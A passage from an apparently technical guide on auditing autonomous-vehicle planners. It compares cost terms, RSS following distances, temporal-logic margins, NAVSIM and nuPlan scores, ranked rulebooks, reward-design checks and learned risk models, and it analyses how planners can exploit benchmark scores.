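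Time to collision misses two kinds of danger. Two cars travelling at 20 m/s with 5 m between them have no closing speed, so their time to collision is infinite, although the second car could not stop if the first braked hard. A car passing a cyclist on a parallel course also has an infinite time to collision, however little room it leaves her. The first case needs a following-distance term, and the second needs a clearance term. Censi and colleagues write clearance as:

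clearance cost = max(0, C₀ − l)

where l is the smallest sideways distance to the obstacle and C₀ is the required one. This is the clearance shortfall from the cyclist example. It stays at zero once the car leaves enough room, so the objective doesn't reward ever wider passes.

### Following distance under RSS

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for reasonable care on the road. It comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, where Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived a minimum following distance from a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The distance is safe if the two cars don't touch:

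d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_lead))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. b_own is the least braking the rear car will then apply, and b_lead is the hardest braking the front car is assumed to apply.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s²:

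- During the response time the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m.
- The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

Raising the rear car's assumed braking rate to 6 m/s², with everything else unchanged, reduces its braking distance to 36.75 m and the minimum following distance to 22.0 m. The same driving, at a following distance of 30 m, breaches the rule by about 10 m under the first assumption and satisfies it with 8 m to spare under the second.

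Other parameters matter as much. With the rear car's braking back at 4 m/s², a response time of 1 s raises the distance from 40.4 m to 56.5 m. If the rear car must allow for unlimited braking by the front car, as if the front car were a stationary wall, the distance is 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that assuming this would make normal traffic impossible and argue that regulation should set the parameters. They also allow different values for wet or icy roads.

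The own-braking figure is a commitment to brake at least that hard once the gap becomes unsafe, not just a statement of what the brakes can do. The proof that the rear car never hits the front one assumes that the rear car brakes this hard. A developer who claims 6 m/s² to justify a 22 m gap has therefore promised that the car will brake that sharply when necessary, regardless of the comfort term. The auditor can check this by measuring both the gap and the braking.

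Measuring the gap alone would also penalize the planner for short gaps it didn't cause, such as when another driver cuts in. RSS then requires a proper response, in which the car limits its acceleration during the response time and afterwards applies at least the minimum braking until the distance is safe again. The audit term should therefore count a short gap as a breach only if the planner created it or failed to respond to it.

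RSS has a separate formula for vehicles heading towards each other, which matters when a car crosses the centre line to pass a cyclist. Both vehicles must be able to stop within the space between them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification study of RSS, describes avoiding the collision as a shared responsibility. This formula adds the two stopping distances, whereas the formula for following subtracts one from the other. With the same response time and acceleration, and braking of 4 m/s² for both, two cars approaching each other at 10 m/s each need a gap of 40.75 m, about as much as when one car follows another at 20 m/s.

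### Road, rules, comfort and progress

The drivable-area term compares the car's outline with a map of the road surface. NAVSIM scores it as pass or fail. A distance in metres is more useful in an audit, because it distinguishes a wheel that clips the kerb from a car that ends up on the pavement.

Each traffic rule needs its own definition. *Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a traffic-light term to the NAVSIM measures, which is 0 if the car goes over a pedestrian crossing against a red light within the next four seconds, and 1 otherwise. Its lane-keeping term is 1 only if the car stays within a set distance of the lane at every time step. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the lane-keeping term in NAVSIM's second version penalises only departures that last for an extended time, and it is switched off at junctions, where the map's centre lines may be unreliable. A car that swings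 wide for half a second could therefore fail the first lane-keeping term and pass the second.

The data can limit these terms as well. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, the driving dataset and simulator from which NAVSIM's scenes come. A program infers nuPlan's traffic-light states from traffic, not from images of the lights. It marks a light green if vehicles are moving through the junction in that direction and red if they are slowing or waiting. Where no vehicle was present, the light's state can't be inferred this way, so an auditor has no basis for a red-light term.

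Comfort terms compare acceleration and jerk with fixed limits. Li and colleagues noticed that a planner can pass such a test on every plan and still give a rough ride, if one plan drifts left and the next drifts right. Their extended comfort term compares each plan with the one before it:

d = √( (1/T) Σₜ (current plan's acceleration at t − previous plan's acceleration at t)² )

The term also compares jerk, turning rate and the change in turning rate between two successive plans, and each difference has its own limit. The auditor therefore can't calculate the term from a test that produces only one plan per scene.

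Without a progress term, a car that never moved would score best. NAVSIM divides the distance a plan covers along the route by the distance that a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, could safely cover in the same scene, and caps the result at 1. Recorded human drivers averaged 87.5% on this measure. The score depends on what PDM-Closed can do, and *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), which introduced the planner, notes that it doesn't change lanes. A plan that waits behind a cyclist therefore loses marks only if PDM-Closed would find a way past.

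### Turning a traffic rule into a signed margin

Many traffic rules concern order and timing, such as stopping before entering a junction or keeping a gap throughout a pass. Temporal logic is a formal language for these rules, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In its basic form it returns only true or false. A variant called signal temporal logic works on measured quantities and also returns a margin, which is positive if the plan satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks the rule. The margin's absolute value is larger the further the plan is from the boundary between satisfying and breaking the rule.

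Take this rule for passing a cyclist: whenever the car is within 2 m of her lengthwise, it must leave at least 1.5 m sideways. If s(t) is the lengthwise distance at time t (zero while they are side by side) and g(t) is the sideways gap, the rule reads:

always, for t from 0 to T: if s(t) ≤ 2 then g(t) ≥ 1.5

The conversion to a margin follows fixed steps. The requirement g ≥ 1.5 has the margin g − 1.5. An "if … then" rule holds when the condition is false or the requirement is true, and the condition is false by a margin of s − 2. "Or" takes the larger of two margins, because satisfying either part is enough. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, because a single bad moment breaks the rule. The result is:

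margin = minₜ max( s(t) − 2, g(t) − 1.5 )

Plan C, which squeezes past the cyclist within the lane, might look like this, with all distances in metres:

| Time | s | g | s − 2 | g − 1.5 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 | −1.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 s | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 s | 0 | 0.8 | −2.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 s | 0.7 | 0.8 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 4 s | 5.7 | 0.8 | 3.7 | −0.7 | 3.7 |

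The smallest margin in the last column is −0.7 m, so the plan breaks the rule by 0.7 m. The narrow gap at the start doesn't count, because the car is still well behind her. A plan that leaves a gap of 1.8 m would have a margin of +0.3 m. The auditor sets the cost term to the size of the margin when the margin is negative, and to zero otherwise.

For a rule containing "eventually", such as a duty to stop before a line, the calculation takes the largest margin over time, because the vehicle has to meet the condition only once.

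An auditor can learn more from margins than from a pass or fail. A car that stops 10 cm short of a red-light crossing and one that stops 3 m short both get the full score under Li and colleagues' term, but their margins are 0.1 and 3, so an auditor looking for violations in slightly harder scenes would naturally start with the first. However, the margin doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts. Because "always" uses only the worst moment, a car that rides beside the cyclist for ten seconds at 0.8 m gets the same −0.7 as one that passes at that distance in a second. If a rule mixes units, the calculation would compare metres with metres per second, so someone has to choose a scale, and that choice works much like a weight.

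### Adding the terms up

The weighted sum from the cyclist example is the simplest way to combine terms. A small breach raises the total cost only slightly, and anyone can read and dispute the weights, which set how much of one term offsets another.

A weighted sum can justify any breach that avoids enough of another cost. If the required clearance is 1.5 m, touching the cyclist is a shortfall of 1.5 m and, at 10 per metre, costs 15. Waiting behind her for 16 seconds, at 1 per second, costs 16, so touching her is the better plan under these weights. A separate collision term with a weight of 1,000 would raise the break-even delay to 1,015 seconds, far longer than any single plan lasts. Large weights work less well for breaches that can be very small. Even at 1,000 per metre, a clearance shortfall of 1 cm would cost only 10, less than an 11-second delay.

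### Gates and averages

Driving benchmarks mostly deal with this by multiplying. A few terms act as gates, with a value of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the rest form a weighted average. The PDM score, which NAVSIM uses, takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used it to choose among its own proposals. Its terms are scores, so higher is better:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

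NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress between 0 and 1, TTC for the time-to-collision test, and C for comfort. Hitting a road user sets NC, and therefore the whole score, to zero. Hitting a static object sets NC to 0.5.

Plan A, which stays behind the cyclist, can be scored by hand. Suppose the car arrives at 10 m/s, slows to her 5 m/s and covers 24 m in four seconds, while the reference planner could safely have covered 40 m. EP is then 24 / 40 = 0.6. The car hits nothing, stays on the road, keeps its time to collision above the threshold and brakes within the comfort limits, so every other term is 1:

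1 × 1 × (5 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 10 / 12 = 0.83

If the car had braked so late that it failed the time-to-collision test, the score would be 5 / 12 = 0.42. If it had hit the cyclist, the score would be 0.

An auditor must apply this formula to each scene and then average the results. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to dataset-wide averages. In the NAVSIM paper, TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, averages 97.7% for NC, 92.8% for DAC, 79.2% for EP, 92.8% for TTC and 100% for comfort. Putting these averages into the formula gives 80.1, but the true score is 84.0. The result is too low because scenes that fail a gate tend to have poor values on the other terms too, and averaging first counts those values against the planner even though the gate has already reduced the score.

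The nuPlan score came earlier and has the same structure. It has four gates: collisions, drivable area, driving direction, and whether the car makes progress at all. Its weighted average gives 5 each to time to collision and progress, 4 to the speed limit and 2 to comfort. Karnchanachari and colleagues call this factor a weighted average but print it as a plain sum, which must be divided by the total weight of 16 to keep the score between 0 and 1. Because the PDM formula lacks the progress gate, a car that stands still for no reason can score 7 / 12 = 0.58 under it, but scores 0 under nuPlan.

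For NAVSIM's second version, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use an extended PDM score:

extended score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

The new gates are driving direction (DDC, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1) and traffic lights (TLC). The average adds lane keeping (LK) and replaces the old comfort term with history comfort (HC) and a comparison of successive plans (EC). *Latent-WAM++* (2026) explains that the calculation drops EC and divides by 14 instead of 16 when the second plan is missing.

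The extended score also applies a filter to every term, which excludes any breach that the human driver in the recording committed too. Cao and colleagues introduced the filter to avoid penalising the planner for errors in the labels or for sensible manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle.

The filter can change which plan scores higher. Suppose plan B's line crossing fails the lane-keeping term and reduces the driving-direction term to 0.5, while every other term is perfect. If the recorded driver waited behind the cyclist, plan B scores 0.5 × 14 / 16 = 0.44, and plan A scores 0.88. If the recorded driver also crossed the line, plan B scores 1. *DriveFuture* (2026) points out that some published results come from a version of the scoring code that predates a correction to the filter, so an auditor who quotes an extended score should say which version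 produced it.

The advantage of gates is that no amount of comfort or progress can make up for a zero. Cao and colleagues chose multiplication because most of their terms are pass or fail and because a collision should weigh heavily on the final score. The exact weights inside the average may also matter less than expected, since the top three places in the 2024 NAVSIM competition stayed the same when the organisers gave all three terms equal weight. But a gate of 0.5 only halves the score, which is a large penalty that more comfort or progress can still offset. And when every available plan gets a zero on a gate, they all score zero, so a plan that leads to a light impact scores the same as one that leads to a fatal impact.

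### Ranked rules

Censi and colleagues propose ranking the rules instead of assigning them numerical weights. A rulebook defines a measure of violation for each rule and specifies which rules outrank others. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, there is a higher-ranked rule that the other plan breaks more severely. An improvement on a lower-ranked rule cannot make up for a worse breach of a higher-ranked one. Unlike a gate, a ranked rule can still distinguish between plans that all break it, because a smaller breach is better.

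Strict ranking suits safety rules much better than convenience. Suppose the ranking for the cyclist is clearance, then line crossing, then delay. Plan C breaks the clearance rule, which eliminates it. Plan B crosses the line and plan A doesn't, so plan A wins regardless of delay. The car would wait behind the cyclist for as long as she stayed in front, even if passing her required only a slight crossing. Moving delay above line crossing makes plan B win, but then saving a tenth of a second would justify any amount of driving over the line.

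Rulebooks avoid this problem because rules of equal rank can be merged into one, for example as a weighted sum. The auditor can rank clearance first and, below it, a single rule equal to 4 times the line crossing plus the delay. The clearance rule still eliminates plan C. Plan A now has a cost of 6 and plan B a cost of 2.8, so the car chooses plan B and overtakes with full clearance. The weights only trade line crossing against delay, so no amount of delay can justify a closer pass.

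The ranking may also be deliberately incomplete. If clearance and line crossing both outrank delay but neither outranks the other, plan A beats both alternatives, but plans B and C are not comparable. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, since regulators could fix the priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers. Some choices are then neither right nor wrong under the written objective, and an auditor should not report them as violations.

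Ranking the rules lets a small difference on a higher rule decide between plans. If two plans fall short on clearance by 30 cm and 31 cm, the first is chosen even if it takes half a minute longer, although the measurements may not be accurate to a centimetre. Rounding the shortfall to the nearest 10 cm would let the lower rules decide such cases. Rulebooks can also become large. The one in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

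Each method gives different results for the three cyclist plans. The table assumes plans B and C match the reference planner's progress and pass the comfort and time-to-collision tests.

| Method | Plan A: stay behind | Plan B: pass over the line | Plan C: squeeze past | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (lower is better) | 6 | 2.8 | 7 | B |
| PDM score | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | B and C tie |
| Extended score, recorded driver waited | 0.88 | 0.44 | 1 | C |
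| Extended score, recorded driver crossed | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | B and C tie |
| Ranked: clearance, line, delay | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | A |
| Ranked: clearance, then line and delay weighted together | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | B |

Plan C does well under both PDM scores because neither includes a clearance term, and combining the existing terms differently would not add one. An auditor should store the separate terms for every plan, in their original units, along with the combined score, so that others can recompute the result using a different method. They could not recover the terms from a score of 0.83 alone.

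## Checking the written objective before using it

A written objective can rank plans in an order nobody would defend. The auditor can find many such faults before testing any planner by making up a few simple outcomes, scoring them, and comparing the scores with what people would choose.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked reward functions from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the publications closely and had to write to most of the researchers for details, because only one of the ten fully described its reward and task settings. Their checks apply equally to cost functions and benchmark scores.

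### Crashing compared with staying parked

The simplest check compares two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way. Either a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, or it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this calculation, and seven of those nine rewarded the crash more than staying parked.

A harder check adds a completed trip and looks for the crash risk at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average. If p is the probability of completing the trip and G is the total reward, that point satisfies:

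G(parked) = p · G(completed) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 100, a crash halfway earns 50 for the distance and loses 200 for the collision, and a parked car earns nothing. If p is the probability of completing a trip, driving and staying parked earn the same on average when 100p − 150(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.6. At that rate the car crashes on two of every five trips, or once every 20 km, and any planner that crashes less often earns more than one that stays parked. To move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 200 to about 10 million.

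Knox and colleagues compared the break-even points with the crash rates of American drivers. As a very low standard, they used an estimated crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, which they calculated by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. Under the strictest, a planner that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would still have earned as much as a parked car. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where road-safety standards don't apply, and the drunk-driving estimate is rough. But even if that estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the strictest function would still be 200 times too lenient.

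Developers have a reason to keep the penalty small during training, since a planner that still drives badly may respond to a large one by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. An audit objective doesn't need a reduced penalty, because auditors apply it to the finished planner.

In the cyclist example, waiting behind the cyclist (plan A) has a cost of 6 and passing over the centre line (plan B) has a cost of 2.8. If a collision adds 1,000, plan B has the lower expected cost until its collision risk reaches 3.2 / 1,000, or about one pass in 312. An auditor who would accept no more than one collision in a million passes needs a collision cost of 3.2 million.

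Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would make the weights easier to justify. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020 when pricing small reductions in the risk of death. If a second of delay is worth one cent, a fatal collision should count as much as 1.16 billion seconds of delay.

### Terms that reward a style of driving

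The reward functions in 13 of the 19 publications rewarded ways of driving as well as outcomes. They encouraged the car to stay near the lane centre, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The lane-keeping and line-crossing terms in an audit objective have the same weakness. The auditor should write down the harm each term stands for and check that the term doesn't penalise a plan that avoids that harm.

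Two terms can also count the same harm twice. A collision term and a repair-cost term both penalize damage to the car, so together they may give that damage too much weight compared with an injury to someone outside the car.

A progress term that credits every metre equally also gives the same average score to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both average 50% progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

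### Trade-offs inside the PDM score

NAVSIM's PDM score gives some odd results on the same kind of check. The table compares pairs of plans that are perfect on every term not mentioned.

| One plan | Score | Another plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no progress | 7/12 | Makes full progress but fails time to collision | 7/12 |
| Puts one corner outside the drivable area | 0 | Hits a cyclist | 0 |
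| Puts one corner outside the drivable area | 0 | Hits a barrier | Up to 0.5 |

The tie in the first row occurs because progress and time to collision both have a weight of 5. The time-to-collision threshold is one second, according to *iPad* (2025), which describes a planner trained on these terms. Standing still therefore scores the same as driving at full pace to within a second of contact. In a single scene, failing the time-to-collision test never raises a plan's score, because the largest possible gain in progress only offsets the loss. Over many scenes, though, a planner can raise its average by failing some of them if it makes enough extra progress overall. A planner that gains 10 percentage points of progress in every scene can fail time to collision in one scene in ten and keep the same average.

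Averaging also weakens the collision gate, which stops progress from offsetting a collision within a scene but not across scenes. Plan A, which stays behind the cyclist, scored 10/12. A plan that passes her with full progress scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it hits her, so it also averages 10/12 when one pass in six ends in a collision. A planner that hit her one time in seven would therefore outscore one that always waited.

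The progress gate in the nuPlan score removes the reward for idling, but it also gives staying put and crashing the same score of zero. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked these same two outcomes incorrectly.

An auditor can't fix all of this by adjusting the weights. Reporting the collision rate separately, with its own limit, at least prevents progress from offsetting collisions.

### Scoring human drivers

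The auditor can settle the easy comparisons with common sense. For the rest, the auditor can run each term on recordings of human drivers. If good drivers often break a term, it may be too strict, the labels in the recordings may be wrong, or the drivers may be taking risks. The auditor has to look at the scenes to find out which.

Published human scores can be misleadingly high, because benchmark builders may have removed scenes where humans scored poorly. *NAVSIM* reports that human drivers scored 91% on the full dataset behind the benchmark, while a simulated car that held its speed and heading scored 79%. The builders then removed scenes where the simulated car scored above 80%, because they were too easy. They also removed scenes where the human scored below 80%, to ensure that an acceptable solution existed and to filter out bad labels. In the remaining test scenes, human drivers scored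 94.8% overall and 100% on the collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision measures.

The filter guarantees those three perfect results. A plan that fails a gate can score at most 0.5, and one that fails time to collision can score at most 0.58, so the builders had removed every such recording before they calculated the human score. The perfect results therefore don't measure how often good drivers break these terms.

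Human drivers lost 9 points on average in the unfiltered score, which allows a rough estimate of how often they failed its checks. If their progress was the same as in the test scenes, it accounts for about 5 of those points. Gate failures in about 4% of recordings would explain the remaining 4 or so, as would time-to-collision failures in about 9%, or a mixture of the two. These failures include labelling errors, so actual breaches by the drivers were probably rarer.

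In the filtered scenes, almost all of the human shortfall comes from progress, which is measured against the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. That planner drove less safely than the humans. In results that Kirby and colleagues list for the same test scenes, its average scores were 94.6% for collisions and 89.9% for time to collision. The human drivers may have lost some of their progress points because they were more cautious.

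The simulator can also lower human scores. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* replayed human trajectories in nuPlan. They scored 94 when the surrounding traffic followed the recording and 80 when simulated drivers controlled the other vehicles. PDM-Closed scored 93 and 92 in the same two settings. The paper attributes part of the human shortfall to the simulator's controller, which sometimes drifts off the intended path. A replayed driver also can't respond when simulated traffic departs from the recording, which probably explains much of the drop to 80. PDM-Closed's 12-point lead in simulated traffic therefore doesn't show that it drives that much better than a person.

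Karnchanachari and colleagues set nuPlan's thresholds partly from natural human driving, so a high pass rate is unsurprising if the auditor tests those thresholds on similar drivers. Recordings from another city, or of drivers whose data was not used to set the thresholds, make a better test.

### Excusing what the human driver also did

NAVSIM's extended score uses a filter that gives the planner full marks on any term the recorded human driver failed in that scene, but this can also hide the planner's real faults.

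The filter applies to whole terms rather than individual events. If a misplaced outline makes the recorded driver appear to hit a parked van, a planner that really hits a cyclist in that scene still gets full marks for collisions. The filter also doesn't account for how serious each breach was, so if the human briefly leaves the lane, the planner can leave it for much longer without penalty.

*WA-JEPA* (2026) explains that the benchmark does not apply the filter to the artificial scenes in its second stage. An overtaking manoeuvre that is not penalised in the first stage can therefore lose marks in the second. In Kirby and colleagues' table, the planners' lane-keeping scores are about 94–96% in the first stage and 50–60% in the second. The missing filter may explain some of that gap, but the second stage also starts the car from displaced positions, where staying in the lane is harder.

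An auditor can avoid these problems by recording the human's and the planner's breaches separately. If only the planner broke a term in a scene, that scene counts against it. If both broke it, someone should compare the two breaches before excusing either.

### Planners built around the score

A planner may also score well in the audit because its developers used the audit score to build it. Knox and colleagues connect this danger with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

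PDM-Closed is a clear example because its method is simple. It finds the centre line of the route and projects other road users forward at their present speed and direction. It then generates 15 candidate trajectories, combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways positions: on the centre line and one metre to either side. It simulates each candidate for four seconds and scores it with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own. The planner selects the highest-scoring candidate unless the simulation shows it causing a collision within two seconds, in which case the car brakes hard.

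This selection step accounts for much of PDM-Closed's success. The car-following rule that generates its speeds scored 76–77 in nuPlan when used alone, while PDM-Closed scored 92–93. Some of the improvement is surely real, since it makes sense to check a plan for collisions before driving it. But a high nuPlan score mainly shows that PDM-Closed can find trajectories that nuPlan scores highly.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) reports that PDM-Closed scored 42% overall in rarer situations, compared with 92 on the standard test. The planner got past a parked car in only the easiest of ten overtaking scenarios, the one without oncoming traffic, and in another scenario it avoided pedestrians by swerving around them at high speed. The new scenarios were harder for every planner, and PDM-Closed still came first overall, so the drop doesn't prove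 that it had exploited the standard score. But it does show that a high standard score is weak evidence of good driving in unusual traffic.

Learned planners can depend on the score in the same way. The planners in *iPad* and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) learn from the benchmark's own terms, and *FlowR2A* uses the PDM score both to build its training rewards and to evaluate the result. DrivoR scored 80.1 with a single trajectory trained only to match human driving, and 90.0 when it chose among 64 candidates using a scorer that imitates the benchmark's sub-scores.

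That ten-point gain may include safer driving, but the score doesn't measure everything that matters, such as passing clearance. If several of the 64 candidates pass the cyclist, with gaps from 0.3 m to 1.5 m, nothing in the score favors the wider gap, so the planner can choose the narrow one for slightly more progress. An audit that uses the PDM score will then give the narrow pass a full score, because it ignores clearance too.

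Kirby and colleagues found signs that tuning for one score can harm another. When they trained DrivoR's candidates to travel farther, its PDM score rose from 90.0 to 90.6, but its extended score fell from 39.4 to 37.8. Longer training also raised the PDM score and lowered the extended score. The extended scores came from only seven scenes, so the size of the fall means little. They nevertheless trained for 25 passes through the data for one benchmark and 10 for the other.

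Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it searches for behaviour that raises the score. Under the Waymo rating that checks a trajectory only at 3 and 5 seconds, a planner could behave badly between the checks without lowering its score. Knox and colleagues describe a way to confirm a suspected loophole. The auditor takes a trajectory that shows the bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the objective rewards the bad behaviour.

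The auditor should ask which terms, thresholds and scenes the developers used, both to train the planner and to choose between versions of it. At least some of the audit's terms should be ones the developers did not use. The auditor can also look for plans that cluster just inside a limit the developers used. Suppose the time-to-collision limit is one second. If the minimum falls between 1.0 and 1.1 seconds much more often in the planner's plans than in human driving in the same scenes, the planner has probably learned where the limit is. Raising the limit to 1.5 seconds will show how much the planner's passing results depended on that exact value.

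The objective also has to be independent of the planner's results. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the planner behaved acceptably. An auditor who does the same can end up with an objective fitted to one planner's behavior. The safest course is to settle the terms, thresholds and code version before seeing that planner's scores, and to publish any later change with the results from before and after it.

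### Hand-set thresholds and learned risk

Even an independent objective depends on numbers that someone chose. If the time-to-collision limit is one second, a car at 10 m/s behind a cyclist at 5 m/s passes the test at a distance of 5.1 m and fails at 4.9 m. The PDM score falls by 5/12 between those distances, although the danger hardly changes. The comfort term has similar cut-offs, including 4.89 m/s² for sideways acceleration.

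One response is to learn which situations are riskier than others, without assigning fixed scores. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that risk, unlike distance, has no measurable true value. Any absolute score therefore depends on coefficients that somebody chose, and a network trained to reproduce the score learns those choices too.

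Their planner, DRiF, learns a map of risk around the car by comparing pairs of places. For each recorded moment, the training program samples 300 points and sorts the risky ones into three classes. The highest is overlap, where the car and another road user would be in the same place at the same time. Next comes a conflict between their paths at different times, and then a place that another road user will occupy. A point in a higher class always counts as riskier. Within a class, the program compares hand-written scores and ignores pairs that are nearly equal. The network then learns by reducing this loss:

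loss = max(0, γ − (r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ is the network's risk value for the riskier point, r₂ is its value for the safer one, and γ is the minimum gap there should be between them. If γ is 1, values of 3 and 2.5 give a loss of 0.5, while 3 and 1 give none. Values of 103 and 101 also give none, because the loss depends only on the difference, so a risk value of 3 can only be interpreted relative to the network's other values.

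Tian and colleagues tested DRiF on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. It completed 167 successfully, compared with 155 for a version trained to predict absolute risk scores and 152 for TransFuser++, a strong planner without the risk training. DRiF collided on 15.9% of routes and TransFuser++ on 22.7%. These results used four camera frames at a time. With a single frame, DRiF completed 148 routes and TransFuser++ 152, so DRiF's advantage depended on the number of frames.

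The results support using relative risk to train a planner. They give weaker support for using it to audit one, because people still chose the three classes, their order and the thresholds for entering them. Under that order, a point that barely qualifies as an overlap outranks even the worst conflict between paths. Tian and colleagues describe their three kinds of risk as a simplified set for testing the idea in simulation and don't claim that it covers real traffic. The finished planner also doesn't use the risk map to choose its trajectory. The map and the trajectory come from separate branches of the network, so a sensible-looking map doesn't show that the plan took the risk into account.

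*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) gives another argument for learning an order. Collisions are so rare in ordinary driving that recordings can't provide an exact risk value for every moment. The paper instead uses a standard model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that situation 1 is riskier than situation 2 depends on the difference between their risk values:

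P(1 is riskier than 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Equal values give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model therefore tolerates some mistaken comparisons, especially between similar situations. The method uses actual collisions as fixed points at the dangerous end of the scale. The paper argues that getting the order right is enough for a system that warns drivers.

Knowing that plan C is riskier than plan B isn't enough for most audits. An auditor also needs to know whether either plan is acceptable and how many seconds of delay the reduction in risk is worth. A planner could be safer than its predecessor in every scene and still be too dangerous to use.

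A learned objective also needs its own audit. Anyone can read a one-second threshold and argue that it should be two, but a disagreement with a network's risk value is much harder to state or settle. The network may fail in unfamiliar places, as the October 2026 cost map did on German roads. If it learned from the same recordings as the planner, they may both fail in the same situations. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward fully without already knowing the correct one, and they consider blind trust in it unacceptable for driving. Their tests, which compare outcomes such as crashing and staying parked, can catch only some of its errors.

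An auditor can still use a learned risk order to look for faults in the written objective. When the learned order and the written objective rank a pair of plans differently, people can judge the pair without knowing which method preferred which plan. If they repeatedly agree with the learned order, the written objective probably has a missing term or a badly set threshold, which the auditor can correct in a form that others can read.

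## Recovering the trade-offs a learned planner makes

Once the written objective is settled, the auditor can examine how the planner itself trades one term against another. The most useful measure is an exchange rate, such as the ten seconds of delay per metre of missing clearance implied by the written weights. For some planners, the auditor can calculate this rate from weights inside the planner. For the rest, the auditor has to infer it from the plans they choose.

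### What a weight tells the auditor

A weight affects a choice only when its term differs between candidates. Suppose the candidates in a typical scene differ by 5 cm in clearance and 3 seconds in delay. With a clearance weight of 10 per metre and a delay weight of 1 per second, their costs differ by 0.5 from clearance and 3 from delay, so delay determines most choices even though its weight is a tenth as large. An auditor can compare the influence of two terms by multiplying each weight by its term's usual spread among candidates for the same scene. The spread between scenes is irrelevant because the planner never chooses between plans for different scenes.

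A weight's effect also depends on the formula of the term it multiplies. *DTPP* (Huang, Karkus et al., 2023) describes a planner whose collision term sums exp(−0.2d²) over nearby road users, where d is the distance to each. Increasing the distance to a cyclist from 2 m to 2.7 m lowers this term by 0.22, but increasing it from 4 m to 4.7 m lowers it by only 0.03. With a weight of 32, the weighted term would therefore fall by about 10 per metre over the first interval and 1.3 per metre over the second. The planner also computes ten new weights for every scene. Five of them multiply unnamed learned features, any of which may also respond to the cyclist, so a low weight on the collision term wouldn't prove that the planner gives the cyclist little weight overall.

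Separate weights are hard to recover for terms that vary together. If every candidate's jerk is numerically twice its acceleration, only the acceleration weight plus twice the jerk weight affects the choice. Weights of 5 and 0 then give the same driving as weights of 1 and 2, and an auditor who read the 0 as indifference to jerk would expect a rougher ride than passengers get. Clearance and line crossing trade off against each other. Many paths between plans B and C gain a centimetre of clearance for each extra centimetre over the line. Only the difference between the two weights matters among those paths, so weights of 10 and 4 rank them exactly as 106 and 100 do.

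*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner from the driverless-car company Motional that applies its weights to scores from a neural network. The network turns each feature, such as time to collision or the largest jerk, into a score between −1 and 1 that also depends on the other features. The weight on time to collision limits how far its score can move the total, but it doesn't show which collision times the network scores as dangerous.

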